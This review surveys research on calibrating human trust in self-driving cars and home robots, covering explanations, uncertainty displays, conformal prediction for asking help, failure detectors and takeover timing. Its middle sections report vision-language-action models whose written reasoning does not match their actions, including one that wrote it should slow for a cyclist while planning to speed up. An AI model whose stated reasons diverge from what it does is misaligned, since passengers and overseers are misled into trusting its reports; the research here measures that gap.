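Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared telling drivers what a car is doing with telling them why. Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, some heard "Car is braking", some heard "Obstacle ahead", some heard both, and the rest heard nothing. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both messages. The car never steered, so these were the drivers' own mistakes. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge and become passive about steering too.

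Drivers who heard both parts of the message drove most safely but felt more anxious, and drivers preferred to hear the reason alone. A manufacturer that chose messages by customer satisfaction would therefore have picked a different one from a manufacturer that counted excursions. The safety result needs confirmation, because the messages had a significant effect on only one of six driving measures, excursions, and each group had 16 people.

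Later experiments have tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. In one scene, the accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". A second version wrongly named a cyclist as the reason, and a third described the car as merging right when it was slowing down.

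| Explanation | Would rely on the car here | Confidence in its driving (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action, correct reason | 37% | 5.2 |
| Correct action, wrong reason | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 16% | 2.8 |

People rated identical driving lower because of the captions. Whether they were right depends on whether the system that mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist also controls the brakes, which a passenger can't tell. If it does, the mistake is evidence of a fault that could matter next time, but if a separate program writes the captions, the mistake is evidence only about the captions.

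These participants could check each message against what they saw on the road. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. Passengers may therefore lose more trust in a machine than they should over errors they can see, and none over errors that nobody can see.

Giving a reason can also help after a machine has disappointed someone. In *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately when asked. Trust fell about as far with or without an explanation, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave one. If the robot was right to put another job first, this recovery improved calibration. But an equally plausible explanation might also restore trust in a robot that had refused because of a fault.

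Longer explanations aren't always better. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated three versions of an assistive robot's explanations and found one significantly more useful than another. They also rated the robot as more dependable with the more useful version than with the third, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of trust, and neither satisfaction nor trust measures whether people could predict the robot's next move.

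### Saying how sure the machine is

Displaying a machine's uncertainty can help people adjust their trust as its capability changes from moment to moment. An owner who knows that a robot has trouble gripping wet glass still has to notice that a particular glass is wet. A robot that detects a poor grip could warn people before it moves the glass over someone's lap.

In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a display that continuously showed drivers how well the car could drive itself. The test took place in a simulated snowstorm, which made self-driving harder. Drivers who saw the display trusted the car less than the others did and took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. The researchers took the lower trust as a sign of better calibration and concluded that the display let drivers do other things without becoming less safe.

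That conclusion holds only when the display is right. The drivers had shifted some of their reliance from the steering to the indicator, which can also miss failures. Suppose that a driver who watches the road catches 90% of the car's failures. If the display warns of 80% of failures in time, a driver who looks away and responds to every warning catches only 80%, so the share of missed failures doubles from 10% to 20%. Looking away would be safer only if the display warned of more than 90% of failures in time. A driver who also kept watching the road would benefit from any reliable display, but the experiment suggests that people don't keep watching.

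The failures that a display misses are likely to be the worst ones. For example, a car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle may show no uncertainty. Designers should check a machine's estimates of its own uncertainty against results before showing them to users. When a robot reports 90% confidence in its grip, about nine in ten of those grips should hold.

### Signals to people outside the vehicle

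Pedestrians have had no training and can't see the dashboard. In ordinary traffic they may look for eye contact or a wave from the driver, which a driverless car can't offer. Engineers have proposed putting lights, symbols and text on the outside of the vehicle instead. Some signals show only whether a person or the automated system is driving. Mercedes-Benz, for example, obtained permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise lights that come on when its automated system is in control. Other signals show that the car is about to give way, and these are the ones pedestrians might rely on for their safety.

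Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested that risk in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a virtual street projected around them. On some trials, the approaching car displayed a signal when it was yielding, and people trusted the car more with the signal than without it. The researchers then included trials in which the signal came on but the car didn't slow down. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants followed the signal and walked into the road, even though they could see the car's speed.

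Some participants got the signal a second before the car began to brake, and others got it a second after. The early signal made people cross sooner. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many people stepped out when the signal failed, though it seems safer to delay the signal until the car is already slowing.

Even a truthful signal can mislead. Suppose a driverless car stops in the nearer of two lanes and displays a walking figure. The car yields as signalled, but the pedestrian may assume the whole road is safe to cross. A van in the second lane may still be moving, and the stopped car may hide the pedestrian from its driver. A display that reports the car's own action, such as "stopping", makes it clearer than an instruction to walk that the pedestrian must decide whether to cross. It also avoids telling a second pedestrian, whom the car may not have detected, that it is safe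 to go. But someone in a hurry may read both displays the same way, and observing crossings with a single car can't show how often people mistake a signal about one vehicle for a signal about the whole road.

### Robots that put their reasons into words

Until recently, engineers wrote a machine's messages in advance and linked each one to an event. Some newer robots and cars generate their own messages using vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce both words and movements. To build one, engineers start with a model that already handles images and language, then train it on recordings of people driving or robots doing tasks.

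Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe how this works in a robot arm. Given the task of putting soup and butter in a basket, the model first writes a plan, a list of what it has finished, and the next step, such as picking up the soup. It then switches from producing text to producing movements, and back to text when it is time for the next step. The training recordings didn't include such plans, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to add them from the videos and checked its work.

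Driving models learn to produce explanations in a similar way. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, gave GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the path a human driver had taken, and asked it to explain the driver's logic. They then trained a driving model to produce both the explanation and the path. The model therefore learned to imitate GPT-4.1's guesses, made afterwards, about why a person drove as they did. Training commonly scores the words and the movements separately and adds the scores, so a model can do well on both without using one to produce the other.

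The connection between what a machine says and how it moves also depends on its design. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examines four driving models. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its movements as one continuous sequence. Two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo write a sentence, and a separate component that draws on the language model generates the path. ORION's planner receives an internal code instead of the text. A passenger reading the text on a screen would see no difference between these designs.

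### Do the words match the action?

The simplest mismatch occurs when a robot makes a good plan but carries it out badly. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a robot arm planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks its plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements. An owner who judged the robot by its plans would expect it to succeed every time on those tasks.

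It is harder to find out whether a driving model's stated reasoning affects how the car moves. Song and colleagues trained models with and without the reasoning and found only minor differences in how well they planned. Removing information about the car's own motion and route made the plans much worse. The team concluded that the reasoning was a by-product. But they compared models that were trained differently, so a model that had learned to reason might still use its reasoning.

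Manalu and colleagues tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. They edited the reasoning of trained models, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", while leaving the camera images alone, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In the newer Alpamayo, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION the average was about 3%, whereas deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path about 16% as far. The paths these two models planned depended on reasoning being present, but only slightly on its meaning.

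If someone changes a car's stated reason to "the path is clear" while its cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the false text and stop. But if the car's actions don't depend on its stated reason, that reason doesn't explain to the passenger why the car acted.

The researchers also compared each model's unedited words with its own path, counting only cases where the text committed to left or right.

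| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second set | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For both versions of Alpamayo, the stated direction predicted the car's path about as well as a coin toss. The test may be a little harsh, since a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. AutoVLA's words matched its path well even though editing them had little effect on it, perhaps because the words and the path both follow the driving instruction the model receives. Such words can help a passenger predict what the car will do even if they don't affect its path. But these predictions could fail without warning when the words and the path respond to different things.

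A system that drives better doesn't necessarily give better explanations. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models' accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of their predicted paths.

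Training can bring what a model says closer to what it does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, checked whether a model's description fitted the scene, whether each step of its reasoning followed from the last, and whether its path matched its decision. On German roads, 27.7% of a basic model's outputs passed every check. The share rose to 43.4% after further training that rewarded accurate paths, and to 61.4% when the researchers also rewarded consistency, though the paths then became slightly less accurate. Gemini both checked the outputs and labelled the examples used to train the consistency reward, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to Gemini's judgement. However, Gemini agreed with most human checkers in 87% to 95% of cases.

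All the models did badly with rare dangers. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded consistently in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. When a cyclist appeared in the road, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

A passenger who read that sentence would probably have felt reassured. Kaufman and colleagues showed that wrong explanations can lower people's confidence in a car that drives well, and it is reasonable to expect that good explanations can raise confidence in one that drives badly. They also cite evidence that explanations don't restore trust when a car drives visibly badly, so the danger comes mainly from faults that haven't shown yet. Someone whose car has described every cyclist correctly for a month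 may believe they know how it will act around cyclists, when they have learned only that it can describe them.

Designers can make a robot's statements more trustworthy by changing its movements to fit them. Wu and colleagues had their robot generate several possible movements, simulate the outcome of each, and carry out the one that best matched its plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, but it requires a good simulation of the room and time to run it. Designers can also give up some fluency and link the message to the signal that controls the action. If a home robot said "waiting for your hand" only while the rule for releasing an object kept its gripper closed, the message would always match what the gripper was doing, though the rule could still be wrong about the hand.

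### When should a machine stay quiet?

Every message takes time and attention. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to say, and a car at 70 mph covers about 88 metres in that time. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, or 25 metres. The driver may have the least time to hear the reason in an emergency, when they may need it most, so the car might have to sound a tone or pulse the brakes first and explain later.

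Badly timed messages can also do harm. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, gave 36 people collision warnings at a roundabout in a driving simulator. Trust grew over time in the group whose warnings had small timing errors and fell in the group whose warnings had large ones. Large errors also made the driving less safe. The fall in trust was appropriate because those warnings were less accurate.

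Saying nothing can also do harm. The firefighters' trust recovered less well when the robot gave no reason, and a driver may not learn that the car's cameras have been blinded until it crashes. Whether a machine should speak depends on how likely the failure is, how much harm it would do and whether the person could prevent it. Suppose that listening to a warning from the home robot takes its owner one unit of effort, and that a warning always lets them prevent the harm. If a pick-up fails 5% of the time and each failure does perhaps four units of harm, a warning before every pick-up would prevent an average of 0.2 units, which is less than the effort of listening. If a handover of hot tea fails 40% of the time and each failure does 20 units of harm, a warning would prevent an average of eight units and is worth giving.

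But if the robot warned before every cup that it might drop the tea, its owner would learn nothing new from the warning and soon ignore it. The demonstration with the beaker should therefore show the robot's general weakness at handovers, and the robot should give spoken warnings only when a cup is wet, too full or slipping.

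## When should a machine slow down, stop or ask for help?

A home robot has to detect that a cup is slipping before it can respond by slowing down, putting the cup on a table, warning its owner or asking for help. It also has to react the same way each time. If it stops for every wet glass, its owner soon learns that it can't handle wet glass, and that it probably has a good grip when it keeps moving. If it stops for some wet glasses and drops others, the owner can't infer much about its grip from seeing it move.

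A robot that reliably detects when it is about to fail is more trustworthy, even if it is no more skilful. Suppose that 40 of a robot's next 100 attempts to hand its owner a cup would fail. It detects 38 of these early enough to put the cup down, and stops needlessly in two of the 60 that would have succeeded. It goes ahead with the remaining 60 handovers, and 58 succeed. The owner would be right to expect success about 97% of the time when the robot goes ahead, although it still can't do two-fifths of the handovers they ask for.

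### Limits and fallbacks

SAE International's taxonomy uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to work, which may include certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A car can easily detect some of these limits, such as when its map shows that the motorway is about to end. Other limits are harder to detect. For example, fog that takes a car outside its domain may also blind the cameras needed to detect it.

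When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, the fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the taxonomy defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk is minimal only compared with continuing the trip. Stopping in a motorway lane can qualify, but the Honda driver in San Antonio died in a car that had stopped in the middle lane.

Stopping isn't always safe for a robot. An arm that freezes while holding hot tea over someone's lap could still spill it, so it should first move the mug back over the table. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a safety filter that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly, or find that no safe movement is left. They want the robot to account for safety in its ordinary planning, and suggest that it can gather information before it does anything irreversible. The robot that moved a cup slightly up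 and down before letting go was gathering information in this way.

### Asking when several actions seem right

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. Its planner, KnowNo, relies on a large language model. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The model writes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Because language models can be very confident when they are wrong, KnowNo first checks the model's probabilities against past cases for which someone has recorded the right action.

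Each past case gets a score

s = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model rated the right action as unlikely. With n past cases, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and a target error rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

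Suppose that score is 0.79. The robot then keeps every action that the model gives a probability of at least 0.21. If the plastic bowl has 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, both pass, and the robot asks which one the person means. If only the plastic bowl had passed, the robot would have put it in the microwave without asking.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the right action passes. The robot carries out that action if it is the only one to pass; otherwise, the person can pick it.

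### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over cases like the old ones, and doesn't apply to any particular case. If one cup in ten is hot, a robot could choose correctly for every cold cup and wrongly for every hot one, and still meet the target. An owner who heard "90% guaranteed" might reasonably expect the robot to handle hot tea better than that.

The target success rate is also an average over the sets of past cases the designers might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in six would, by chance, give a true success rate below 87%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets.

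The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, because a case from a new kitchen may not resemble the old ones. A robot could collect new cases at home with its owner, though labelling 400 single-step examples took the researchers about an hour and a half. Tasks with several steps need separate treatment. If each of five independent steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores a whole task by its worst step, so that the target applies to the task.

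In the original experiments, one robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, and another fetched and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The "simple rule" adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a set level.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
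| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simple rule | none guaranteed | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simple rule | none guaranteed | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, it has described the scene correctly and the person answers correctly.

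A robot can also meet its target by asking nearly all the time. When GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, replaced Google's PaLM 2, the plans still met the target, but the rate of help requests rose from 67% to 86%. Both models are long out of date. A current one should need less help, but it would still have to ask about preferences that nobody had told it.

### Detecting a failure under way

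A robot can choose the right cup and still mishandle it. *SAFE* (2025) notes that vision-language-action models succeeded on 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones. Its detector is a small network that computes a failure score at each step from the robot model's internal values. Conformal prediction, applied to successful runs, sets a threshold that changes over the course of the task. A score above the threshold triggers an alarm, which can stop the robot or call a person.

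This guarantee limits only false alarms. If the designer sets the error rate at 5%, at most 5% of successful runs like those used for calibration should trigger an alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee, even though it would miss every failure.

The detector in *SAFE* scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% by chance. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. On real robots, the average of their detectors' miss rate and false-alarm rate was about 26%, even with the best scoring method for each test.

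The best recent figures on failure detection come from a surgical robot. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show after a short series of movements. The detector raises an alarm when the actual image is too unlikely under that prediction. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs of each task. They then tested the detector on 320 failures and 80 successes.

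| Camera | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot's wrist, main model | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| On the robot's wrist, average of four training runs | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Fixed, main model | 53.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, average of four training runs | 51.2% | 3.1% |

The fixed camera had the lower false-alarm rate in both comparisons but missed more than half of the failures. The wrist camera missed 1.3% of the failures that the researchers caused on purpose, for example by forcing the gripper open, but 12.2% of those that happened naturally. A manufacturer that tested only staged faults would therefore overestimate its detector. All the tests used simulations or synthetic tissue.

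On average, the wrist camera's alarms came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to stop an instrument from pulling on tissue it has gripped badly, but a dropped mug of hot drink can land in someone's lap in a quarter of that time. To prevent a scald, a detector would have to react to a poor grip before the mug slips. *FailureSpot* (2026) assesses detectors moment by moment, which is more informative for this purpose than one overall result for each run.

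Failure detectors are still least reliable when conditions change. When Xu and colleagues gave their robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, detectors calibrated under normal conditions sometimes flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a detector for such changes by adding clutter and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With one controller on a real arm, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73. With another, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for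 flagging every run. The comparison is a little harsh on the detector because the researchers averaged its score over many thresholds, including some that produce few alarms. Still, an owner who moves the robot to a different kitchen shouldn't assume that it is working properly just because it hasn't raised an alarm.

### Handing control to a driver

Drivers of a Level 3 car may look away until it issues a takeover request. The time budget is how long they then have before the car, at its current speed, reaches its limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on these requests. In one large analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, measured up to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. A few drivers take far longer than most, so a budget based on the average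 gives them too little time.

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over from an automated car, and Mercedes-Benz gives them ten. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested seven seconds on 57 people in a simulator. Each person took control nine times at 100 km/h to get round a crash 194 metres ahead. In denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt more rushed. They did best when they had five or six seconds left after regaining control. Mercedes-Benz's ten seconds would give that margin only to drivers who respond within four or five.

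These participants were probably better prepared than most owners would be. They had practised, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting. A real driver might have been watching a film for an hour.

Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and one study reviewed by Liang and colleagues found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore favour varying the time allowed, setting it to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a margin.

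Drivers can respond quickly to a take-over request without being in control of the car. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers reacted faster to more urgent requests but handled the car more roughly, and the whole take-over took longer. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes a stage with no control, then one in which drivers steer too far, and then stable driving.

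Some of the fastest takeovers may be the least safe. In a simulation described in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, between 17.9% and 25.6% of participants took control before they had looked back at the road, so for a moment neither they nor the car was watching it. The share fell below 2.6% when an earlier message had told participants to monitor the road.

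Some drivers will handle a takeover worse than others, whatever message the car gives them. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the main predictor of a successful takeover, ahead of driving experience, and carmakers can't select their customers for working memory. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers could hardly stabilise the car in some situations. The researchers recommended that the car stop automatically, without asking the driver.

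A late request for help moves risk from the machine to the person. Suppose a car at 100 km/h detects roadworks ten seconds ahead. If it asks the driver to take over at once, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to do so has 7.3 seconds left. If it first spends six seconds looking for its own way through, the same driver has 1.3 seconds, or 36 metres. Waiting spares drivers some unnecessary requests, because the car will sometimes find a way. When it doesn't, the driver faces a harder problem than the car did, because less time is left, and may also be blamed if the car crashes.

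Crash statistics can hide this transfer. Tesla attributes a crash to the automation if the automation was active within the five seconds before impact. If a Level 3 manufacturer used the same cut-off and gave drivers seven seconds to take over, a driver who took over after 1.5 seconds and crashed at the end of the seven would have been in control for 5.5 seconds, so the crash would count as manual driving.

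### Asking a remote operator

A driverless taxi can't count on its passenger to take over, because the passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive. It can ask for remote assistance, which SAE International distinguishes from remote driving. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, for example by confirming that it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, while the car keeps driving itself.

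A remote assistant is trained and on duty, so they should be more ready to respond than a driver absorbed in a film. But they see the scene through the car's cameras, need time to understand it and depend on a working connection. So before a car requests help, it has to be able to wait safely, and remote assistance mostly shortens stops rather than preventing them.

Many cars may also need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars needed a minute of help every two hours, about eight assistants would be busy on average, and a team of 12 would usually cope. But if a power cut put out the traffic lights and every car asked at once, the last would wait more than 80 minutes. Something similar happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Waymo said that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests delayed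 the answers and added to congestion.

Whether a household robot should ask its owner or a remote operator for help depends on the problem. The owner knows which mug they want, but an operator may be better at freeing a jammed gripper, if the owner is willing to let a stranger look through the robot's cameras.

### When stopping does harm

A machine that stops by itself needs nobody's attention, but it may harm other people. The most serious example is the Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in October 2023. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the car stopped after the impact, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it, and travelled about 20 feet (six metres) before its final stop. Pulling over would have been a sensible fallback after a minor bump, but here it dragged the pedestrian along the road because the car hadn't detected the pedestrian's position.

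Blocking the road is a more common complaint. NHTSA identified a "pattern" of autonomous cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Some cars drove into emergency scenes and froze (Torres, 2026, *Self-Driving Cars Keep Blocking First Responders. Feds Want Answers*). Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked responders there (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). Passengers have also complained of sudden stops (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).

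A pattern of incidents doesn't establish how often robotaxis block fire engines, and human drivers block them too. But Waymo's comparison of crash rates doesn't count ambulances delayed by stationary robotaxis, so it can't show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles more than human drivers do.

Whether to stop depends on what the stop would do as well as on the danger of continuing. Stopping is the better choice if

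p × H_go > H_stop

where p is the chance that continuing goes wrong, H_go the harm if it does, and H_stop the expected harm from stopping, including harm to other people. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of scraping a barrier, which would do five units of harm. Continuing then costs 0.5 units on average. On an empty street, where a stop costs 0.1, the car should stop. In front of a fire engine, where a stop might cost 20, it should creep past or back away. A car that can't recognise a fire engine will get this wrong however well it estimates p.

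### How often should a machine ask?

People who receive too many requests for help may start approving them without reading them. Suppose a robot that uses conformal prediction acts alone in 40 of 100 tasks and gets 36 right. In the other 60 it asks its owner to choose from a list of actions, which includes the right one 54 times. An attentive owner picks the right action all 54 times, for a total of 90 successes. An owner who always accepts the first suggestion might be right in only 30 of the 60, for a total of 66. The robot has followed its rule in both cases, but the guarantee doesn't hold in the second because it depends on careful answers.

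As a robot becomes more skilful, a larger share of its requests for help can be false alarms. With the surgical detector's error rates, a robot that fails 40% of its handovers would give about 38 correct alarms and 1.5 false ones per 100 attempts. If an update cut the failure rate to 2.5%, about half of the alarms would be false. The designer could raise the alarm threshold after each improvement, but the detector would then miss a larger share of the remaining failures.

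A driver whose car asks for help only once every few months gets little practice and has good reason to expect an uneventful trip, so monitoring the driver, as some Level 2 cars do, matters more when requests are rare. Short planned periods of manual driving might help drivers keep their skills, much as handing a task back for ten minutes helped people in the flight simulator. An early message to watch the road demands less of the driver than a request to take over, and the car can withdraw it if the problem goes away.

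The wording of a question affects how easily people can answer it by habit. People can say yes to "Shall I continue?" without thinking, while "The white mug or the blue one?" requires the owner to choose. Such questions suit preferences, which only the owner knows. But the robot can quickly test for itself whether a hand is supporting the mug, and if the test fails, it should keep its gripper closed without waiting for permission.

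## How can trust be measured and corrected as it changes?

A robot cannot sense its owner's trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people say, what they do and how their bodies react. These measures often disagree, partly because some of them measure reliance rather than trust.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. In Bonnie Muir's, people report how well they can predict a robot from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 publications and found 16 studies that used an established scale by Jian and colleagues. Other studies used a single question written for that study. People can't fill in a questionnaire while they are busy interacting with a robot, so researchers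 often wait until the end of the session. But one study in the survey found that reports made during an interaction reflected trust better than a report at the end.

Researchers can measure reliance without interrupting anyone by counting how often an owner takes a cup out of the gripper, presses the stop button or looks up to check. However, reliance can differ from trust. Gaze is also ambiguous. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen when she was probably looking at her phone.

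Bodily signals such as brain activity, heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin provide a continuous record, but few of the surveyed studies used them. Guo and Yang (2020) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that the sensors can be intrusive or sensitive to noise. The signals are also hard to interpret. An owner's heart may race because they expect a spill or because they have just climbed the stairs.

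Trust ratings and behaviour can change independently. In the Hertfordshire house, visitors rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but complied with it about as often. One experiment in the survey found that people thought a more human-like system was more benevolent but relied on it no more than before. Researchers should collect both measures, because someone with only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

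### Three ways to score calibration

Most of the surveyed studies assessed calibration by comparing groups. If people trusted a reliable system significantly more than an unreliable one, the researchers took this as a sign of calibration. But suppose one group's trust averages 85% for a robot that succeeds 60% of the time, and another's averages 97% for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time. The difference in trust could easily be statistically significant even though the first group overtrusts its robot by 25 points.

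Other studies calculate the correlation between trust and capability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this because it connects the two more closely, but trust can be badly calibrated even when the correlation is perfect. The correlation measures how consistently trust follows capability, regardless of the starting level of trust or the size of its changes. If a robot's success rate is 50%, 60% and 70% on three days, and its owner trusts it at 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is exactly 1 although trust is 20 points too high every day. The correlation is also 1 if the owner's trust goes from 20% to 60% to 100%, which is too low on the first day and too high on the third.

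A third approach, which 18 of the publications used, compares people's reliance with the ideal amount. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the ideal number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images would count as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust. This method can show that reliance is too high or too low, but not why, since someone might delegate 18 images because they are tired. It is also harder to use with systems that act in the physical world, where researchers may have little to observe except the moments when people take over.

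Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to estimate the machine's success rate, which puts trust and capability on the same scale. Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated works much less well, because someone who overtrusts a robot will usually believe that their trust is about right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used such self-assessments because it had no measure of the system's performance, but it acknowledges that a direct test of calibration needs independent evidence.

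Subject to these limits, the survey found that people generally distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones, though some studies found they trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. Their trust also depended on the system's history. People rated a system that had fallen from perfect reliability to 80% as less reliable than one that had always been 80% reliable, and didn't give full credit to a system that had improved. In another experiment, one inaccurate system lowered trust in similar systems that worked independently of it. This conflicts with the process-plant results that Lee and See reported, so functional specificity may depend on the setting.

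The survey's search ended in November 2022, and none of these results came from field studies. The insurance institute lent drivers cars to use on real roads for four weeks, but it measured only reliance. A field study of calibration would also have to record how much drivers trusted the car and how well it drove.

### A model of changing trust

Even in a laboratory, people can't report their trust every few seconds. Guo and Yang estimate it between reports from the robot's record of successes and failures. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. The first, α, grows with good experiences, and the second, β, with bad ones. The estimate is the distribution's mean:

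trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Suppose someone starts with both parameters at 2, and that a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. (These weights are illustrative.)

| Experience | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the robot | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After one failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
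| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

One failure lowers trust by 17 points, and the robot needs 15 successes to restore it. The same failure lowers an experienced user's trust less. If α were 100 and β were 20, trust would also start at 0.83, but a failure would lower it by only two points. The model therefore reproduces the common findings that trust depends on its previous level, that failures usually count for more than successes, and that trust becomes more stable with experience.

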